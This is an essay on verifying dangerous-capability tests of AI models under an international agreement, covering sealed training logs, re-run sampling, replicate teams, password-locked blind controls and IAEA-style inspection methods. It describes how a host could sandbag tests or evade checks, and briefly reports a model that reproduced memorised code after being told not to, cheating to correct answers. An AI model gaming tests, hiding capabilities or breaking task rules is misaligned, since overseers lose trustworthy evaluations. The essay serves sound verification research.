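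The method misses a modest amount of extra data added in a few places. It also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, where the model produces its own training data during training, so nobody can fix the data in advance. This is a serious gap for capability tests, because OpenAI relied mainly on reinforcement learning when it tried to make gpt-oss dangerous. A host could log each attempt and reward as it occurs, and observers could repeat some of the training updates. They would also have to check that the attempts came from the model, which means reproducing its random choices and the practice servers' responses. None of the prototypes described below does this.

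### Why honest re-runs differ, and how to make them match

Computers round their results, so the order of a sum can change the answer. If a machine keeps four digits, 1,000 + 0.4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 leaves it there. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1,000.8, which rounds to 1,001. A chip adds thousands of numbers in parallel, and different chips group them differently. The tiny rounding errors grow from step to step.

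Researchers can now remove these differences, but doing so slows training. Xia and colleagues fixed the order of operations on one type of chip, then repeated 2,100 steps on models of 7 to 14 billion weights, and every result matched to the last digit. Training a 7-billion-weight model this way took 13% to 50% longer. Donaghy and colleagues made the results match across different kinds of hardware, so that someone with an ordinary computer can repeat any step, but training took about five times as long as with optimised software. A fivefold slowdown would be prohibitive for the enormous runs that produce new models. Fine-tuning for a test is much smaller, so two governments could probably use either method.

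Exact matching requires the neutral site to have the same chips and software as the host, which may be difficult if the host designs its own chips or the other side cannot buy them. It leaves no margin of error for a forger to exploit, but a mismatch can still be innocent, such as when a stray particle flips a bit in memory. The low-trust draft recommends that the parties agree beforehand on how to investigate mismatches. Otherwise, the host could cheat with little risk by blaming every mismatch on the equipment, or observers could soon wreck the agreement by treating every mismatch as cheating.

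### How many segments to re-run

Suppose the log consists of many short segments and a share q of them are false. If observers pick n at random, the chance that they hit at least one false segment is about

1 − (1 − q)^n.

With 5% of segments false and 60 re-runs, this is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%.

| Share of segments that are false | 20 re-runs | 60 re-runs | 300 re-runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 99% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
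| 5% | 64% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 18% | 45% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 6% | 26% |

The chance of success depends very little on the length of the run. Sixty re-runs repeat 6% of the work in a log of 1,000 segments, but only 0.6% in a log of 10,000. However, the host must not know in advance which segments will be re-run. *SciCheck* (2026), a system for checking scientists' training runs, picks them using public random numbers that don't exist until the hashes are on record.

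Random checks are very good at catching a host that claims work it never did. If the host skipped half the training to keep the model weak, five re-runs would expose it 97% of the time. But random checks will probably miss a single false segment. If a host trained honestly for 999 segments and swapped in a damaged copy of the model in the last, 60 re-runs would find this only 6% of the time. Observers should therefore always re-run the final segment and also look for sudden jumps in the weights, which Choi and colleagues could see when they spliced two training runs together.

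Focusing checks on suspicious segments saves time only if the cheating looks suspicious. Xia and colleagues drew most of their checks from steps where the reported numbers looked odd and the rest at random. When they planted steps with four times the declared learning rate, this mixture took 49% or 67% less time than purely random checks to reach the same 90% chance of picking a false step. When they planted skipped adjustments, which looked normal, it took 38% more time. They calculated how many checks each method needed from the locations of the false steps, which real observers would not know.

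The same researchers ran a complete audit on a 7-billion-weight model. They trained it for 100 steps, planted three falsehoods in the log, sealed it and drew ten steps at random to check. The checker accepted seven and rejected the eighth, where the log recorded no change in the weights but the re-run produced one. Training had taken about six minutes and the check took about two and a half. With a run this short, observers could repeat every step instead of a random sample.

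### How close the tools are to use

Another approach, the *zero-knowledge proof*, would avoid the neutral site. It is a mathematical certificate that someone did a calculation correctly, and it does not reveal the private data used. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports producing such proofs for fine-tuning that changes only a small set of added weights. Each step took 17 to 31 seconds to prove, so a run of 1,000 steps would need roughly five to nine hours if the host proved them one after another. Checking the final proof took less than a fifth of a second.

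In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues describe six largely separate layers of checking that states might combine. Three are technical: security features in the chips, network taps, and sensors such as power meters, backed up by re-runs. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. They judge that a state could probably get round the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. The human layers could start sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know about the cheating and how loyal they are. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) likewise rates proof-of-learning as still needing research and development.

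Baker and colleagues considered work that occupies thousands of chips for months. A capability test is smaller, so observers can guard one room, count its chips and watch the cables. This lets them use some physical security in place of unfinished technology. But the smaller scale also makes it easy for the host to do other work somewhere else.

### An accurate log of a poor run

If all of this works, observers know how much logged work the metered machines did, on which model and in what order. They also know that the host didn't discard an inconvenient result. This last point matters because the host could otherwise fine-tune its model five times, get scores of 13, 12, 11, 9 and 8 out of 20, and report only the 8. With a complete log, observers would find the other four runs, and the agreement could make the best score count.

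A host can avoid the problem by never doing a good run in that room. In the earlier example, fine-tuning on suitable solutions raised the score to 13, while fine-tuning on correct but poorly suited solutions raised it only to 9. Either run would produce a log in which every segment is real. The share of false segments is zero, so the formula gives 1 − 1^n, which is zero for any number of re-runs. The same is true if the host sets the learning rate too low, or uses reinforcement learning that rewards tidy reports when the task is to break into a server. Xia and colleagues state explicitly that a passed audit shows that the checked segments agree with the sealed record, but does not prove that the model is good or how much computing the provider used. They also exclude from their scope harmful data that the provider openly declares.

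A log can still help observers judge quality if they are allowed to read it. An expert might notice that the model was still improving when the host stopped, or that the learning rate was a tenth of the usual one. But giving observers this access conflicts with the secrecy that makes logs acceptable to the host. Hashes, zero-knowledge proofs and sealed computers work well for checking facts that both sides have agreed in advance to check, such as whether the host used the declared data. To judge whether that data was a sensible choice for the model, an expert would normally look at it and try something else.

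### Ordinary training as a benchmark of effort

Sealed logs of ordinary training would spare observers some of these judgements and help them enforce the sample clause's rule that the host use the developer's own recent methods. To improve a model at programming, engineers try many settings, discard most of them and put a lot of compute into the best. If the logs showed that the developer usually made 40 trial runs before settling on a recipe, but made only two for the hacking test, observers could ask for the other 38 without accusing anyone. They could also compare the learning rate, the amount of data and when the engineers stopped training.

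The host would have to start early and deposit hashes of its training logs as the work happened, so that it could not later fabricate a year of records showing low effort. It would reveal only the entries needed for a comparison, and a computer at the neutral site could make the comparison and release a single figure, such as the number of trial runs per recipe.

Comparing a host's official test with its daily work still fails for skills that the developer never tries to improve. A host that knows observers will make this comparison also has a reason to move its best work to machines without meters.

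Inspectors might find a private rehearsal in the same logs, but only if it ran on machines that keep them, and checking a whole country's chips for one small run is nearly impossible. Shavit's scheme was designed for the largest runs. Chips would save hashes of the weights they hold at random times, inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, and a register of owners would make it difficult to build hidden stocks. Shavit estimates that 232 inspectors could police ten million chips worldwide for training runs of about 10^25 operations, fewer than the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

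Catching a rehearsal takes far more inspections than catching a large training run. For a host with 100,000 chips, Shavit's formula requires about 24,000 chip inspections a year for a 90% chance of catching a run the size of GPT-3's within a month. A rehearsal of 10,000 chip-hours is almost nine times smaller and would require about 212,000, so inspectors would have to examine every chip about twice a year. Shavit says the scheme does not cover small-scale training, including the fine-tuning of existing large models.

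Logs of ordinary training would also be among the most valuable documents a developer owns. They contain the training recipes, data choices, rewards and failed experiments, and a rival could save months by learning which ideas did not work. Even chip-hours alone could reveal when the next model is due. A single figure from a neutral computer gives away much less, but repeated tests would show how the figures change. If the number of trial runs for hacking tripled in a year, a rival would learn where the host is putting its effort. A host might accept a few narrow comparisons for a skill it already sells, because rivals can already guess much of the answer. It would be least willing to share the logs of military work, which could contain its best methods for the skills that worry the observers most.

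## What replicate runs can reveal

Even when a log shows that the host did the work it described, observers can ask for another run. A *replicate run* repeats the whole test with the same model and exercises, whereas re-running segments of a log only confirms that the recorded work took place. What a replicate reveals depends on who runs it and whether they may change the method.

### Who repeats the test, and by which method

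Having the host's own team repeat its recipe shows how much of the score was luck, and makes it risky for the host to report the worst of several attempts. Suppose a model has an even chance of solving each of 20 exercises. It will average 10, but the lowest of five runs will typically be about 7. A host that ran the test five times in private and reported the 7 would probably get a higher score when it repeated the test in front of observers. The repeat would also be unlikely to match a score the host had made up.

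A second team can follow the host's recipe, using the same prompts, tools and training data. Observers then don't have to rely on the host's staff to carry it out properly, so this kind of replicate can also expose a broken tool or a careless operator. But if the recipe leaves out fine-tuning, the second team will too. The model in the earlier example would again solve about 2 exercises, which would show only that this recipe produces a score of about 2.

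A second team can also choose its own prompts, tools and training. Only this kind of replicate can show that the recipe was weak. A team that fine-tuned the model well would get it to solve 13.

### Three teams that miss together

Suppose a model has a dangerous capability and each of three teams has a 60% chance of finding it. If their results are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%. If all three must instead follow the same recipe, which has a 60% chance of working on this model, they will succeed or fail together. The chance that all three miss the capability is then 40%, the same as for one team.

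Free teams are not fully independent either, because they read the same papers and use much of the same software. Suppose there is a 20% chance that no method the teams know can reveal the capability, and that otherwise each team has a 75% chance of finding it. Each team's overall chance is still 60%, but all three now miss the capability about 21% of the time. The last column below is calculated with the earlier formula, again assuming that observers initially put the probability of the capability at 0.4.

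| How the teams' failures are related | Chance that all three miss the capability | Probability of the capability after three low scores |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 6.4% | 4% |
| Teams share a 20% blind spot | 21% | 12% |
| All follow one recipe | 40% | 21% |

With the shared blind spot, even a hundred teams could not push the probability much below 12%. A government that wanted that probability under 10% would do better to look for a team with unusual methods than to add another like the rest.

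### How big a gap has to be

Suppose the host's model solves 20% of 50 exercises and a second team gets it to solve 36%. If p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and n is the number of exercises, the standard error of the difference is

√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n ).

The standard error of the gap is 8.8 percentage points, so the 16-point gap is 1.8 standard errors. If the two set-ups were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 7% of the time. With 200 exercises, the standard error falls to 4.4 points and the same gap is 3.6 standard errors. Chance would produce a gap at least that large about 3 times in 10,000.

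The formula assumes the two teams used different exercises. If they used the same ones, observers can learn more by comparing the results exercise by exercise. Suppose the host solved 10 of the 50 and the second team solved 18, including 9 of the host's 10. The results then differ on ten exercises, nine of which only the second team solved. If the set-ups were equally good, a split this lopsided would happen only about 2% of the time. Fifty exercises may therefore be enough after all.

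Repeated attempts also reduce the effect of luck on test results. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports hacking tests in which two unnamed models tried each exercise up to ten times. On one set of 79 exercises, one model solved 45 on some attempts but failed them on others, and the other model did the same on 39. A single attempt at each exercise would therefore have measured luck as well as skill. The uncertainty shrank over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so after that point, observers who want a more precise comparison should ask for more exercises rather than more attempts.

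### How far honest teams differ

A large gap between teams' results may arise because one team had a better set-up, even if no team held back. Observers therefore need to know how much results differ when every team is trying. The best evidence comes from government institutes that have tested models together.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes how the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in late 2024. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all three gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore got 89.9%, Britain 94.8% and the United States 96.4%. The institutes then shared their code and read the transcripts together. They traced the differences to the cap on the length of the model's reasoning and the way the software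 picked out its final answer. After the correction, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

Singapore's low score came from an unintentional fault, which the institute might never have noticed without the other two results. But the three institutes had no reason to prefer a low score, and they shared everything with each other. If a second team got a higher score, a host could refuse to share its own code, or look for faults only in the other team's work.

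The institutes' results differed more on SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer. They deliberately used different prompts, which produced a gap of 9.4 points. The model scored 73.3 with Britain's basic instructions and 77.5 with Singapore's prompt, which added four examples. It scored 82.7 in the United States' run, where the institute had it reason step by step and spent more time on the wording.

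Observers could allow for this kind of spread. The three SQuAD2.0 scores have a standard deviation of about 4.7 points, so the gap between two such teams would have a standard deviation of about 6.7 points. Adding this to the sampling error cuts the 16-point gap on 200 exercises from 3.6 standard errors to 2.0, and more exercises could raise it to at most 2.4. These figures are only an illustration, since three teams' scores on a reading test are a poor basis for judging a hacking test. But extra exercises cannot settle whether the host's team made a weak effort or was just less skilled.

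The spread may be smaller in other kinds of test. In the hacking exercises that Seah and colleagues describe, neither the wording of the prompt nor the removal of a single tool had a statistically significant effect. The models usually found a way round a missing tool. The choice of exercise set mattered most. According to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025), three members of the network ran these tests. They divided the work rather than all repeating it, so the results are better evidence about settings than about differences between teams.

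### American tests of Chinese models

Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models, so the US government can test these models without the developers' help. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is responsible for this testing. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* noted that the government recently renamed the center.

CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. DeepSeek had reported that the model was about level with American models released two months earlier, but CAISI found it similar to GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had chosen its benchmarks in advance, and it reproduced DeepSeek's score on a set of graduate-level science questions to check that it was running the model properly. Most of the disagreement seems to come from the choice of tests. DeepSeek's model scored 74% on a public set of programming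 problems, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 79%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private, they scored 44% and 60%.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found a similar gap. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, had placed its model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding, but CAISI measured it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Its math scores were also 5–10% lower without a math prompt that Z.ai had published. A second team may need such advice from the developer to do well, and a host could withhold it.

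CAISI's own scores may also be too low. It acknowledges that its scores on the public programming problems tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its prompts, harness and token budget. It kept the harness and budget the same for every model so that the scores would be comparable. A second team that fails to beat the host's score may therefore also have failed to bring out the model's full ability.

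These developers wanted high scores, so the comparisons do not show how far a reluctant host could lower a score. Developers' and outsiders' findings can also agree. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) gives Zhipu's newer model 54.4%, more than double its predecessor's score, on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that the model's ability to write attack code had more than doubled, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

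Other outsiders' results for GLM-5.3 are hard to compare. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that in tests by the security firm Irregular, the model completed 3 of 13 attack scenarios at least once. Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Anthropic's own Mythos. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, to which CAISI belongs, put it about four months behind the leading American systems. Each team chose its own exercises and methods, so nobody can tell which one got the best performance from the model. An agreement should let a second team choose its methods but require it to include the host's exercises.

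### How nuclear inspectors detect a lean

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has long compared two parties' measurements of the same thing. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) explains that a state lists its nuclear material and the agency checks the list against its own inspection data.

Inspectors measure a random sample of containers and subtract each result from the operator's figure. One very large difference suggests a mistake or missing material. Small differences are normal, but they should fall on both sides of zero. Suppose the difference on a single container typically varies by 1%, and the operator overstates every container by 0.4%. No single container will look odd. But averaged over 100 containers, the random variation shrinks to 0.1%, so the overstatement is four standard errors from zero. Multiplying the average difference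 by the number of containers in the store gives an estimate of how much missing material the false figures conceal.

Observers could do the same over a series of AI tests. If the host's scores were nearly always a little lower than the second team's, the pattern would be stronger evidence of weak effort than any single gap. The second team might just be better, so observers should also compare the two on harmless skills. A host team that keeps up in mathematics but regularly falls behind in hacking is more suspicious than one that is behind in everything, although it may only lack a hacking specialist. The evidence would build up slowly, since a country may have only a few models a year near the trigger.

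The method depends on inspectors who can take their own measurements. IAEA inspectors can bring instruments and send samples to a laboratory, but observers who only watch a host's test have no figure of their own to subtract from the host's. To get one, they need access to the model and people who are good at elicitation. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, estimate that international nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Two governments could borrow engineers from their own companies more easily than an international agency could hire them. Inspectors' training would also go out of date quickly if AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect.

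### Blind controls

Nuclear inspectors can check a scale with a known weight. The equivalent in an AI test is a *blind control*, a model that the observers know has a hidden capability. They give it to the testers without telling them about the capability.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) tests laboratories in a similar way. In its proficiency tests, it sends each laboratory samples that may contain traces of relevant chemicals mixed with other substances. The laboratory has to identify the relevant chemicals by a deadline, and it fails if it reports a chemical that isn't there. Laboratories know when they are taking a proficiency test, so a pass shows what they can do when they try. For real samples, the OPCW uses at least two laboratories and includes control samples, some of them blank, so the analysts don't know which vial came from the inspected site.

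For an AI test, observers could give the testing team several password-locked models as controls, without the passwords. Assume again that honest testers find a capability 90% of the time and slack testers find it 30% of the time. If the agreement requires the team to find the hidden skill in at least three of four controls, an honest team passes about 95% of the time and a team that is slack throughout passes about 8% of the time. With a single control, the slack team would pass 30% of the time.

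Blank controls, in which a model known to lack the skill receives the same fine-tuning, would also be useful. If that model's score rose too, observers could estimate how much of the improvement comes from teaching the skill and how much from uncovering existing ability.

Passing shows that a team can bring out that kind of hidden skill in that kind of model, but it is no evidence of the team's effort on the host's own model if the team can tell the two models apart and hold back only on the real test. The host's engineers use their own model every day and would probably recognise its style, speed and size. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a team failed to recognise a copy of its own reference model, but only after the other side had disguised it.

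A better control might be a copy of the host's own model. At the jointly guarded site described earlier, a neutral technician could lock some of the hacking skill the model has already shown, in the copy, and see whether the host's team recovers it. The copy would behave much like the original, and the observers would never hold the weights. But this control can test only the recovery of skill the host has already revealed. If the model had openly solved 7 exercises, the team could honestly recover those 7 and still avoid the training that would raise the score to 13.

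A control has some value even when the host recognises it. If the host's testers pass the control using a certain technique, and users later bring out a dangerous skill in the released model with the same technique, the host cannot claim that its testers didn't know how. This slightly raises the chance of eventually catching slack testers.

### Who could be the second team

A rival laboratory in the host state would have the necessary skills and chips, and the weights would stay in the country. It might also welcome a competitor's model crossing the trigger. But if two laboratories regularly test each other's models, each has reason to go easy on the other, and both depend on the same government, which could privately ask for a low score. Domestic outsiders can certainly be capable. Zhipu had researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities and several Chinese security firms red-team GLM-5.3,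 and ChinaTechNews reports that this work uncovered 2,436 verified vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, but everyone involved wanted to find them.

A team from a neutral state would be harder for the host to pressure. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated, although two-party treaties have nearly always used the parties' own inspectors. The United States and China may struggle to find a country that is both skilled and neutral. Britain has one of the most experienced institutes, but that institute worked with its American counterpart on UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a test of a Chinese model. A skilled team also needs good access. According to TechInformed, the way the model was hosted limited the two institutes to selected tests. Their overall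 estimate was less certain because it relied on ExploitBench alone.

The rival state could supply the team itself, but it would have a stake in the result, and the direction of its bias may depend on what the score is used for. After an earlier CAISI evaluation of DeepSeek's models, the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", as MeriTalk reported. A low score for the Chinese models suited the US government then, but the government would prefer a high score if that placed duties on China.

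Private firms such as Irregular could do the work for a fee. A firm that hopes for more business from the host will learn to report little capability, so the two governments should pay it from a joint fund and choose it from a list that both accept. They could also promise it a bonus for beating the host's score, which would give it a reason to try hard that the host's team lacks. A bonus also rewards cheating and excessive training, so the agreement would have to limit the training, and someone would have to read the transcripts of successful runs. For example, in an evaluation separate from the simulated attacks, Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after being told not to, which let it reach correct answers by breaking the rules (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*).

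A host can influence even an independent team's result. It could delay access, forbid fine-tuning, hold back a helpful prompt, or supply a version that refuses dangerous requests. It could also mention its own low score, so that the second team stops trying to do better once it reaches that score. The observers should pick the team by lot after the host has sealed its score, and keep that score from the team until the team has finished. The team should get as much time as the host had and the same freedom to train the model. The higher score should count once someone has ruled out cheating and leaked answers.

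Under these rules, even one free team would reduce what the host gains from slack testing. Suppose a host knows its model has the capability, and a second team would independently find it 60% of the time. At least one of the two teams finds the capability 96% of the time if the host makes an honest effort, and 72% of the time if it is slack. The host therefore saves 0.24L by being slack, compared with 0.6L when nobody repeats the test. With a penalty of twice the loss, the catch rate needed for deterrence falls from 30% to 12%. If the host can make the second team follow the host's weak recipe, the required catch rate stays at about 30%.
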